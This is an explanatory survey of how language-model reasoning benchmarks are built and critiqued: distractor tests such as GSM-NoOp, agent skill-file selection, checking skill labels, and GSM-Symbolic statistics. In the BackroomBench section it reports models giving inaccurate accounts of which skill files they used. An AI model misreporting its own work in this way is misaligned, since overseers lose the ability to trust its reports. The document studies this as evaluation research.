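Experimenters can also put the distractor in the test question by adding a fact that seems to call for an operation but doesn't change the answer. A model that works out which operations the problem needs should score as before, while a model that habitually uses every number will make mistakes. A model can easily learn this habit from school problems, where nearly every number matters.

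Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a test of this kind called GSM-IC. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, and added one irrelevant sentence at a time. In one problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that each last two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence is about a neighbour who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. With one style of prompt, the model applied the 10 months to the soap and answered $960. With another, it didn't use the 10 but left out the fact that a bar lasts two months and answered $96, so a distractor can evidently cause mistakes even when the model doesn't use it.

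The main model was Codex, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. When prompted to reason step by step, it solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every altered version tested for only 6% of the problems. Part of the drop may have a cause other than distraction, because Shi and colleagues had selected problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. With the same prompt, Codex solved only about 60% of the larger set they selected from. The selected problems probably included some that it had solved by luck, and any change in wording could have undone those successes.

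Comparing different kinds of added sentence largely avoids this difficulty, since each kind is added to the same problems. As with examples in the prompt, sentences that were closer to the problem made the test harder. The model solved 80.7% of the problems when the sentence was off topic, such as one about someone's shoe size, and 63.1% when it was on topic. It solved 68.3% when the sentence mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, and 76.6% when it was about a stranger. Accuracy was only slightly lower when the numbers in the sentence were similar in size to those in the problem (70.2%) than when they were very different (74.6%).

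Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. So the model could solve many of the problems it had got wrong, and its first score partly reflects how Shi and colleagues prompted it.

### GSM-NoOp and its re-run

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made a stronger claim from a similar test. They changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, then added statements that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. They called the result GSM-NoOp, for "no operation". In its best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

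GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to about 63%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%, and the small model Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, all without the extra statement. This didn't restore the lost accuracy for several models, although some weaker models did much better. The researchers concluded that models tend to convert statements into operations without understanding them, and that the models' reasoning may be closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to logic.

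That conclusion depends on the added statements being irrelevant. Two other published mistakes show that some are more clearly irrelevant than others. In one, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off, which is plainly wrong because Liam is paying now. In the other, someone buys 10 loaves and 10 muffins, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer, $60, ignores the donation. Both o1 models left out the donated items and got $39. But the question makes the donation a condition, and people don't usually mention a condition unless it matters, so $39 is a reasonable answer.

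Researchers reran the test in March 2026 to find out how much of the drop came from questions like that. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the researchers made their own. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to add an irrelevant but plausible numerical statement to each of 1,000 questions, guided by the three published examples, and got 945 usable questions. They then tested Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original study came out. On the full set, they found almost the same drop as in 2024.

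Next, they had GPT-5.5 classify each added statement as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It labeled only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) truly irrelevant. One of these mentioned unpaid days off that a worker had taken in an earlier month. GPT-5.5 rejected a remark that a review had found three of a basketball player's shots to be worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes his total. On the remaining 117 questions, the models scored 0 to 2 points below their accuracy without distractors, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

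GPT-4o, an old model, did badly on the full set and well on the filtered one, so progress in AI can't explain the difference. The researchers' explanation is that the models reasonably guessed that a fact in the question was there for a purpose.

But the filter is a weak point, because both auditors were language models. Claude Opus 4.6 also classified the statements and kept 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. The two models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either model's selection, so the result depends less on GPT-5.5's strictness. A deeper worry remains that a model may label a statement as truly irrelevant when models find it easy to ignore. The filter would then remove hard but fair distractors along with the unfair ones, and removing either kind would shrink the drop.

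The sample is also small. If about one answer in twenty switched between right and wrong, the standard error on 117 questions would be √(0.05/117), or 2 percentage points. A test of this size could easily miss a real drop of 4 or 5 points, but not one of 30. The original problems have not been released, so nobody outside the original team can check how many were ambiguous. The kiwi problem does not seem ambiguous, since small kiwis still count toward the total.

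The re-run gives good reason not to treat the 2024 drop as a measure of how badly models reason, but it doesn't show that all the original mistakes were reasonable. Testing that would require careful readers to solve the same problems, because a distractor has to be irrelevant to a reasonable reader, not just to the person who wrote the answer key. If most of them subtract the donated loaves, a model that does the same has followed the ordinary reading of the question; otherwise, its mistake counts against it.

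### Distractors that are irrelevant by construction

Another approach is to generate each problem so that the relevant facts are known from the start. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a test called GSM-DC. Each problem starts as a graph whose points are quantities and whose arrows show which quantities determine which others. A program finds the path of calculations that leads to the answer, adds quantities off that path, and turns the whole graph into sentences. In a simple case, the Arts Campus has three T&T Supermarkets, and the number of Zion Markets in the Science Park is one more than that. Another sentence gives the number of Zion Markets on the Engineering Campus, which is irrelevant to a question about the Science Park.

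A distractor sentence doesn't change the correct answer. On five-step problems, going from one distractor to fifteen reduced Grok-3-Beta's accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. These figures count a solution as correct only if every equation is right. Final-answer accuracy fell less, so the figures overstate how often distractors led to a wrong answer. Fifteen extra sentences also make a problem longer and the useful facts harder to find. To separate that effect from errors caused by using the wrong quantity, one could add the same amount of text with no quantities in it.

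Yang and colleagues also describe the error rate as roughly proportional to *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors and δ grows with the number of steps. For Grok-3-Beta at five steps, they give δ as about 0.49. With that exponent, the error rate should rise by a factor of 15^0.49, or about 3.8, between one distractor and fifteen. It actually rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. Distractors may still do more harm in longer problems, but this formula doesn't fit the measured error rates.

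Their training experiment is more useful for understanding where the weakness comes from. After training on problems without distractors, a small model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, solved 82% of new problems of that kind but only 36% of problems with distractors. After training on problems with many distractors instead, it solved 82% of problems without distractors and 78% of those with them. Every quantity in the first training set was needed, so a habit of using them all would have worked perfectly, and nothing would have pushed the model towards a better rule. As with BERT and the HANS sentences, failing the test didn't mean the model couldn't learn the task. But on problems that had distractors and more steps than any in training, the model trained with distractors solved only 19%, against 13% for the model trained without them.

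### Choosing from a library of skills

For agents, a "skill" often means a file of written instructions for a kind of job, such as checking a report for compliance, sometimes with scripts attached. The file describes an operation and is not itself an ability. Companies may keep many such files in a shared library, so an agent has to find the one it needs among distractor skills, which are other files that look suitable.

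Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, chose tasks where the right skill file makes a large difference. Across these tasks, agents succeeded 17% of the time with no skill files and 68% with the right ones. They then added five distractor files to each task, two unrelated and three similar to the right file but inapplicable. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 24% of tasks with no files, 80% with the right files, and 76% with the right files and distractors. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 18%, 88% and 80%. Both models' success rates are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 tasks, so GPT-5.5's 4-point drop may represent two tasks.

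The distractors had a clearer effect on which files the agents used than on whether they succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro's selection score fell from 98 to 78, while its success rate fell only from 72% to 70%. Either the agent recovered from its wrong choices or they weren't very harmful. The score can also be too low for a careful agent, because it can count a file as selected when the agent only read it and decided not to use it.

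A separate test avoided that problem by letting the models read as many files as they liked before naming the ones they would use. Zhu and colleagues gave each model 50 distractors and varied how similar the distractors were to the right files. They scored each choice by F1, which is twice the number of right files chosen, divided by the sum of the number of files chosen and the total number of right files. A perfect choice scores 1, and leaving out a right file or including an unnecessary one lowers the score.

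| Model | F1 with 50 random distractors | F1 with 50 highly similar distractors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Distractors from the same field but without that close similarity fell in between. Every condition had the same number of files, so similarity must account for the difference. This is the most direct evidence here that near neighbours are the stricter test. An evaluation with only random distractors would have rated GPT-5.5 almost as highly as Opus 4.7 and would not have shown the 0.12 gap between them.

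Zhu and colleagues also increased the number of distractors to 50,000, using real files from public collections. GPT-5.5's F1 fell to 0.33 and Opus 4.7's to 0.46. With so many real files, though, some of the supposed distractors could probably work for the task. An agent that picked one would lose marks for a sensible choice, which is the same problem GSM-NoOp has.

The *SkillCoach* experiments compare the right files with no files, and then add distractors to the right files. They don't measure how often an agent succeeds with the wrong files alone, so we can't tell from them how much of the jump from 24% to 80% depends on having the right instructions. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (Hu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison with wrong files alone, in a test called BackroomBench.

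Their main test has 300 true-or-false logic problems with invented words, so that a model can't answer from memory. In one, Alex is a numpus, every numpus is a lorpusoid, every lorpusoid is a shumpusling, and every shumpusling is loud, so Alex is loud. Each problem also has three misleading chains of rules that end in the opposite answer. A model that applies rules only forwards stays out of these chains, but it can enter one if it reverses a particular rule, for example by assuming that every shumpusling is a lorpusoid.

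The correct skill file explains how to apply rules forwards. In one control condition, Hu and colleagues kept the file's title but replaced its contents with a related procedure, which tests an answer by trying to prove its opposite. In another, they supplied a complete procedure for a different kind of problem. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points for five of the twelve models.

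| Model | Accuracy with no file | Correct file | Related contents, correct title | Irrelevant file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29% | +52 | −1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 39% | +49 | +7 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | +17 | +1 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | −5 | −1 | −2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | −1 | 0 | −1 |

GPT-5.4-mini's skill-specific gain is about 53 points, and almost none of it comes from simply having a file to read. Rewording the correct file or giving it the wrong title made little difference, with gains of 56 and 50 points, so the model was responding to the procedure rather than to particular words or the label. GPT-5.4-nano's 7-point gain from the related procedure is small but probably real, since it corrected 26 answers and introduced only 6 errors. That procedure also involves applying rules forwards, so it may have helped because it shares part of the targeted skill.

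Only the first three models in the table gained more than 3 points from the correct file. None of the six models tested on 283 competition mathematics problems gained that much. The "correct" file for those problems gave general advice about breaking a problem into parts, which the models may not have needed.

Without a file, the two GPT-5.4 models scored below the roughly 50% that guessing would give. Like BERT on HANS, they must have been making a systematic error, and following the misleading chains would produce one. Both models got 100% on a separate set of problems without misleading chains, but those problems were also short, so the result doesn't prove that the chains caused the errors.

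Hu and colleagues also added a false rule to the correct file, allowing the model to apply rules backwards. GPT-5.4-mini still gained 50 points, so the false rule mostly didn't lead it to wrong answers. GPT-5-mini had solved every problem unaided, so it clearly had the skill, but it fell to 81% when given the file with the false rule. One could call that poor understanding or excessive obedience, and the score doesn't distinguish them.

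The irrelevant file also shows a weakness in counting changed answers. Hu and colleagues say a model relies on a skill if its answer changes when they supply the file. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B relied on the correct file in 29% of problems, but on the irrelevant one in 44%. Its accuracy hardly changed with the irrelevant file, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A model that is close to guessing on true-or-false questions may change its answer after almost any change to the prompt. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 56% with the correct file and 10% with the irrelevant one, so most of its changes seem to depend on what the file contained.

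The models' own reports were a poor substitute for this comparison. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini which files it had used, it listed the irrelevant file for every logic problem. On the short problems, eight models reported using the correct file every time, although removing that file changed none of their answers. These eight models' reports could still be true, because the models may have followed the file to answers they would have reached without it.

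## Whether a skill label names a single ability

A comparison between targeted and distractor skills is only as reliable as the labels that define them. To divide 4,158 by 7 on paper, for example, a pupil finds that 7 goes into 41 five times, multiplies to get 35, subtracts to leave 6, brings down the 5 to make 65, and continues in the same way to reach 594. This procedure requires multiplication, subtraction, place value and keeping track of the steps. A model that gives the wrong answer may have made a mistake in any of these, but a skill-stratified test set counts every failure as a failure of division.

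A model can score low on division without being especially weak at it. A long division that takes three rounds, each with an estimate, a multiplication and a subtraction, has nine operations. If a model gets each operation right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete the division correctly with probability 0.95⁹, or about 63%. Judging by its scores, it would seem able to subtract but not divide, even though it is equally reliable at every operation.

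Two labels can also name the same ability. For example, a model might handle subtraction and the addition of negative numbers in the same way. Neither skill could then serve as a distractor for the other.

Most skill lists depend on human judgement. Even KhanSkill's labels come from people who wrote exercises for students. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Automatic Student Model Discovery*, Li, Cohen and colleagues (2011) call hand-made lists "highly subjective" and cite earlier findings that such lists often miss distinctions that matter for teaching.

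### Learning curves in education

Education researchers can check such lists against data. If a label names one thing that students learn, their error rate on questions with that label should fall smoothly with practice. If it covers several, the next question may need one they haven't practised, and their error rate will jump.

LearnLab (2019), a learning-research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example in which a single skill called "Geometry" produced no smooth learning curve, but 12 narrower skills did. LearnLab lists three signs that a label needs revising: a jagged curve, no apparent learning, and error rates that are unexpectedly high or low. A jagged curve can have other causes, though. For example, errors may rise late in the curve because weaker students get more practice problems.

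Researchers often fit the curves with the additive factors model. For a question that needs one skill, it gives the probability *p* of a correct answer as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* + *β* + *γT*,

where *θ* is the student's general ability, *β* is how easy the skill is, *γ* is how fast students learn it, and *T* is how many times this student has already practised it. A question that needs several skills gets a *β* + *γT* for each. *Closing the loop* (2017) describes the usual routine: fit the model, look for labels with bad curves, guess what hidden knowledge some of the questions require, split the label, and fit again. On one set of geometry data, a list revised in this way predicted students' answers significantly better than the original.

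Koedinger, McLaughlin and Stamper, in *Automated Student Model Improvement*, tried an automated version of this search on eleven data sets from educational software. In at least ten, it found a list of skills that better predicted answers not used to fit it.

However, better prediction doesn't prove that the new labels name real skills. *Exploration of the Robustness and Generalizability of the Additive Factors Model* reports that adding a random skill label can sometimes improve the predictions. The model treats all questions with the same label as equally hard. When they aren't, an extra label can improve the fit just by accounting for some of the difference in difficulty.

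### Skill lists for language models

No published study seems to have run this whole procedure with a language model as the learner. *Using LLMs for Knowledge Component-level Correctness Labeling in Open-ended Coding Problems* (2026) used a model only to judge which skills students had applied correctly in their programs. The students' error rates, calculated from those judgments, fell with practice, as they should.

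*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) came closest to drawing learning curves for models. It tested saved copies of models from different stages of training on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. One simple task turns "run" into "running", another puts a word in capitals, and a composite of the two turns "run" into "RUNNING". If the composite depends on both simple skills, a model shouldn't master it before either of them. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite reached a fixed level of accuracy no earlier than its components. In 19 it reached that level before one component, and in three it did so before both.

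Those exceptions give reason to doubt the labels, since a model can't rely on a skill it doesn't yet have. The simple question might also be hard for an unrelated reason, such as its wording. The 54 agreements are weaker evidence, because two operations are usually harder than one, and models take longer to reach a fixed accuracy on harder tasks whether or not the tasks share an ability. Liu and colleagues describe a stricter standard from an earlier project, Skill-it!, which counts one skill as a prerequisite of another only if training on the first reduces the data needed to learn the second.

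Cognitive diagnosis, another educational method, infers each test-taker's strengths from their answers and a table of the skills each question requires. It does not need a record of practice. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that experts wrote this table in earlier studies of language models. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automated this step in a study of 9,523 questions and 3,811 models. GPT-4o-mini named the skills, and a clustering program merged the 13,276 distinct names into 100 groups.

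Some of the results look like real skills. Solving one puzzle about people trading books requires following both the order of events and who holds what. Models with high estimates for both skills solved it 74% of the time, compared with 33% and 22% for models with high estimates for only one, and 10% for models with neither. Three annotators checked 780 pairings of a skill with a question and accepted 83.6% by majority vote. But a group named "Quadratic Formula" includes a question about the greatest value of (*a* + *b*)/*a* for given ranges of *a* and *b*, which involves no quadratic.

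We can't tell from the accuracy of the predictions whether 100 is the right number of skills, or whether these are the right ones. About 72% of the time, the system gave a question that a model got right a higher probability of success than one it got wrong, whether Arda and colleagues used 50 skills or 500. In a separate test on 200 new models, the system reached 68.2% without any of a model's answers and 69.3% with 7,618 of them. Nearly all of its success in ranking questions therefore came from estimating how hard each one is for models in general. The skill profiles were more useful for predicting a new model's overall score on each benchmark, where they cut the average error from 9.5 percentage points to 4.2.

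Researchers can also use test scores to define the skills. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) does this with factor analysis, which groups tasks on which the same models tend to do well. The analysis produced eight groups, but two language models proposed names for them and people refined the names, so labelling the skills still required judgement. Scores that rise together across models also needn't reflect a single ability. Better-trained models may be better at both subtraction and translation, even if nothing inside any of them serves both tasks.

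### Disabling one ability at a time

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) studied what ten popular benchmarks measure by trying to disable one of a model's abilities at a time and checking which scores fell. For each of ten abilities, they had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They used these to find the parameters that mattered most for that ability in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024.

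They scored the importance of each parameter *w* as |(∂*L*/∂*w*) × *w*|, where *L* measures how badly the model does on the questions. This score estimates how much *L* would change if *w* were set to zero. They then set the top 1.024% of parameters to zero, but only in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. When they also included the attention layers, which carry information between positions, the model repeated itself incoherently.

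The impact of an ability on a benchmark is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappears:

impact = (original accuracy − new accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy).

If a model's score fell from 85% to 79% on a test where guessing gives 25%, the impact would be 6/60 = 0.10. For each benchmark, the table compares the ability its name or purpose suggests with the ability that had the largest impact.

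| Benchmark | Ability we might expect | Its impact | Ability with the largest impact | Its impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | Long-term knowledge | 0.091 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense and causal reasoning | 0.026 | Inductive reasoning | 0.064 |
| LogiQA | Deductive reasoning | 0.019 | Temporal reasoning, tied with commonsense | 0.033 |
| Natural Questions Open | Long-term knowledge | 0.086 | Spatial reasoning | 0.094 |

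Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities, and that those with similar labels draw on different mixtures. For example, the abilities with the largest impact differ between CommonsenseQA and Natural Questions Open, although people often group both as tests of knowledge.

The first conclusion is plausible, but these numbers support it only weakly. Strangely, the deletion meant to disable commonsense reasoning hurt CommonsenseQA less than almost any other deletion did, and trivia questions seemed to depend most on spatial reasoning. The benchmarks' names may be misleading, or the deletions may have removed something other than the intended abilities. Kim and colleagues don't report whether deleting the "deductive" parameters hurts the deductive questions much more than the nine other sets, which would help show whether the deletions hit their targets. On MBPP,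 a set of programming problems, all ten deletions had an impact between 0.09 and 0.13, which is what we might see if each had simply damaged the model in general.

The published impact scores also don't match the published accuracies. Deleting the parameters for contextual recall lowered accuracy on Natural Questions Open from 17.9% to 12.0%. That is an impact of 0.33 under the formula, but the paper lists 0.09. The same deletion should give 0.05 on GSM8K, but the paper lists 0.07. The rankings in the table may therefore be wrong.

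To check the labels, ten volunteers each sorted 50 of the questions by ability, and they chose the intended ability 92.2% of the time. This is good evidence that people see the questions as tests of those abilities, but it doesn't show whether the model has ten corresponding abilities.

### Three skills in formal logic

Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, began with a subject where the parts of a skill are unusually well defined. They wrote 1,500 problems of three types:

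- **Validity:** given some premises and six possible conclusions, pick out what must follow.
- **Symbolization:** translate a sentence into a logical formula, so that "All raths are uffish" becomes ∀*x*(*Fx* → *Gx*).
- **Countermodel construction:** show that an argument fails by describing a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

For instance, "All raths are uffish" and "Bungo is uffish" don't imply that Bungo is a rath. Two uffish objects are enough for a countermodel, if one is a rath and the other is Bungo, who isn't. A logic program checked the answers to the last two types, so a correct formula counted even if it differed from the expected one.

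Half of the validity and symbolization problems used plain English and half used nonsense words from Lewis Carroll. "A human chased a donkey that chased it" became "A borogove snicker-snacked a tove that snicker-snacked it". If models had been relying on information about humans and donkeys, they should have scored lower on the nonsense problems, but their scores barely changed. The nine models averaged 81.1% on validity in English and 82.8% in nonsense, and 68.1% and 66.0% on symbolization. The nonsense sentences keep words like "all", "if" and "not", so a model could still be responding to familiar patterns in those.

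Most of the models did much worse on countermodels than on the English validity problems. GPT-4o got 85% of the validity problems right but only 10% of the countermodels. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 94% and 13%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 94% and 42%. Qwen3-32B was the exception, with 97% and 89%.

Rabern and colleagues take the general pattern as a sign that models judge validity by surface patterns rather than rules. Differences between the tests could also explain it, because each skill has its own answer format, and choosing from six conclusions is a different task from inventing a structure that meets every condition. Of the failed countermodels, 73% were well formed but didn't work, so badly formed answers aren't the main cause. But Qwen3-32B wrote reasoning about 7.5 times as long as the others did, so some of the other models may have lacked working space rather than the skill. All these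 models date from 2025 or earlier.

A training experiment on the small model Llama-3.2-3B checks the labels more directly. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after fine-tuning.

| Training examples | Symbolization | Countermodels | Validity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 symbolization | +80.7 | 0.0 | −4.3 |
| 100,000 countermodel | −3.0 | +15.7 | −6.4 |
| Both sets | +84.0 | +25.6 | −5.7 |

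The model improved greatly at translating sentences into formulas and searching for countermodels, but its validity score fell slightly, even though the two skills can in principle be combined to judge validity. So the label "logic" would have been too broad for this model. It is less clear whether the skills are separate inside the model. Training on hundreds of thousands of formulas may have made it worse at picking from a list, which would hide any real gain in judging validity. The extra countermodel gain from training on both sets could mean that the two skills support each other, or just that the model had twice as much training.

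### Supplying one step at a time

*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model fixed and changes how much of the solution the question supplies. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Finding her daily income takes an addition (3 + 4 = 7 eggs used), a subtraction (16 − 7 = 9 left) and a multiplication (9 × 2 = $18). When a model fails such a problem, An and colleagues ask again with the first result filled in, then with the first two, and so on up to the last step, and record how many results the model needs before it succeeds. In their example, the model still failed when told how many eggs Janet uses, but succeeded when also told how many remain.

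A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided the problems into steps, and An and colleagues kept only those it could solve at every level of help. They tested six models with two to eight billion parameters. On a set of problems about dates and times, Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B had almost the same accuracy (31.8% and 32.5%). But on 65 problems that combined finding overlapping times with counting meeting slots, Qwen2.5-3B failed 23% even when given every step but the last, while Granite-3.3-8B failed only 8%.

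Other combinations were much easier for one model than for another. On 61 problems about converting units and adding durations, Qwen2.5-7B solved 67% without help and the rest with help. Llama-3.2-3B solved 10% without help and still failed 59% with the most help available.

An and colleagues also asked about each step separately, and some of the skill labels look wrong in those results. On "extracting quantitative data from text", one of the most common skills in GSM8K, the models scored between 11% and 29%, yet the same models solved between 78% and 94% of the full GSM8K problems. They probably could not have done that without extracting the numbers from the text, so the separate questions were probably unclear out of context or tested something else.

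Filling in results has its own ambiguity because each one removes a skill from the problem but also shortens it, and the help always starts from the first step. The model that needed to be told about the nine remaining eggs may be bad at subtraction, bad at combining subtraction with multiplication (as An and colleagues interpret it), or unreliable over two steps of any kind. When they replaced the filled-in results with uninformative text, accuracy on problems that the models had solved with help fell from 100% to about 12%. So most of the improvement came from the results rather than the new wording or the extra attempt, but this still doesn't identify which skill was missing.

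### Testing a label before relying on it

A benchmark designer can treat each label as a prediction about what will change a model's score. The earlier model, which gets each of the nine operations in a long division right 95% of the time, completes about 63% of the divisions correctly. So does a model that errs only in subtraction, where it is right 86% of the time. If the designer fills in the three subtractions and leaves the other six operations to the model, the first model should rise to 0.95⁶, or about 74%, and the second to 100%. Filling in the three multiplications instead should help the first model just as much but not help the second at all. The designer can run this test on any model that accepts prompts. Because the designer supplies three results each time, a shorter problem can't explain why the second model improves only when given the subtractions.

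A second test is whether training transfers. If "division" names one ability, training a model on half of the division questions should help with the other half, even when the halves differ in format or in the size of the numbers. It should also help more than the same amount of training on a distractor skill, such as subtraction. If training on subtraction helps just as much, the division score largely measures subtraction, and the designer should split or rename the label. If neither kind of training helps, the result is harder to interpret, because the training may have failed for other reasons.

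Asking people whether each question needs the skill on its label is still useful because it catches badly written questions. But their agreement can't replace the other tests, and a label that passes those tests on one model needs to be checked again on the next, as the problems about units and durations show.

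## Rewording familiar problems and changing their numbers

Even when a test's skill labels are accurate, a model can score well because it saw the problems in training. GSM8K, the source of several of the tests above, has been public since 2021, so many models may have trained on it. One check is to change details that shouldn't affect how a problem is solved, such as names and numbers. If a model was relying on the original text, its score should fall.

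To do this for many problems, researchers turn each one into a template. In one GSM8K problem, a woman has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. The template has blanks for her name and the four numbers, and it stores the solution as the formula total − blocks − animals − rings. A program fills in the blanks and calculates the new answer. The table shows the original, a variant from the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, and another variant with invented numbers.

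| Version | Blocks | Animals | Rings | Total | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| GSM-Symbolic variant | 71 | 47 | 30 | 238 | 90 |
| Invented variant | 27 | 12 | 6 | 64 | 19 |

All three need the same operations, but the arithmetic in the GSM-Symbolic variant is harder. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) includes an answer to this variant from one small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. The model added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80, and wrote that the problem contained an error. The wrong sum is an arithmetic error, while subtracting in the wrong order looks more like a failure to follow the problem. A benchmark score counts the answer as one failure and doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes.

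### The GSM-Symbolic results

In early 2024, Srivastava and colleagues made a "functional" version of the MATH competition problems, in which the values can change from one test to the next. Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic that October. They picked 100 GSM8K test questions at random, wrote a template for each, and generated 50 variants per template, which gave them 50 test sets with one variant of every question in each. They tested 25 models, with eight solved examples in the prompt. Alongside GSM-Symbolic, they published GSM-NoOp, which adds irrelevant statements to the same templates.

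Most of the models did worse on the variants, but by very different amounts. The last column below is the standard deviation of a model's scores across the 50 sets.

| Model | Original questions | Average on variants | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 3.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 3.5 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 3.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 3.4 |
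| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.9 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 1.6 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that contamination or pattern matching might explain why some models scored lower on the variants. The results for GPT-4o and o1-mini give little support to either explanation, since these models did about as well on the variants as on the original problems.

Changing only the names left the average score close to the original, while changing the numbers lowered it more. The models seem not to have depended on exact wording, but they could still have recognised a problem from its numbers and recalled the answer, which new names don't change. New numbers make the remembered answer wrong and may also make the arithmetic harder, so the larger drop could come from memorisation, weak arithmetic, or both.

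Some of the other variants were designed to be harder. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. A longer version lowers the price again after 25 minutes, and the longest also takes 25% off bills over $10, making the answer $18. With two such additions per problem, Gemma2-9B-it's average fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 88.0%, while o1-preview scored 94.0%. Each added step is another chance to make a mistake, so we can't infer from these drops whether a model had memorised anything.

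### Why 50 variants are not 50 independent questions

A model that can't work out phone charges will probably fail all 50 versions of the phone problem, so those 50 failures are roughly one piece of evidence about the model. When Długosz and colleagues tested Gemma-2-27B-it, it got every version right or every version wrong on 56 of the 100 templates, so the later versions of those templates added almost no information.

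A standard formula for grouped data shows how much this matters. If *ρ* is the correlation between a model's results on two variants of the same problem, then 5,000 answers in groups of 50 give about as much information as 5,000/(1 + 49*ρ) independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.5, that is about 196 answers. Generating more variants of each template would add very little, so learning more requires writing more templates.

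Mirzadeh and colleagues first judged the drops informally, by how far the original score was from the average score on the variants. They later added a test of whether that average differs from the original score, treating the 50 set scores as separate measurements. Most of the drops were statistically significant by that test. For Phi-3.5-mini, the standard error of the average is 3.4/√50, or about 0.5 points, so a drop of 5.9 points looks very large.

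But the original score also comes from one set of 100 questions. If nothing were special about the original wording, that score would vary like any other set's, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. A gap of 5.9 points is only 1.7 times that, which is mildly surprising at most. Phi-2's gap of 11.6 points is more than three times its standard deviation and is much harder to attribute to chance.

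*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) re-analysed the published scores. Testing each model separately, Ivanova and colleagues found that three did significantly worse on the variants, one significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. They then compared original and variant scores across two groups of seven models, chosen to avoid closely related models. The *p*-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one, were 0.047 and 0.078. They called this weak evidence of a general decline.

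They also explained why scores varied so much from set to set. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found it notable that Gemma2-9B's best set was more than 12 points above its worst. But if a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, so gaps of that size among 50 sets are normal. The real scores varied somewhat less than this calculation predicts, probably because every set used the same 100 templates.

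Two of the four significant results in the ICLR Blogposts analysis probably come from mistakes in the published table. The table shows Gemma-7B falling from 50.0% to 25.6% and Llama3-8B rising from 61.0% to 74.6%. Each model's average and standard deviation on the variants are identical to those of its instruction-tuned version, and three other pairs of models match in the same way. Two different models are very unlikely to agree so exactly over 5,000 questions. When Długosz and colleagues ran both models themselves, Gemma-7B scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, while Llama3-8B fell from 55.0% to 47.4%.

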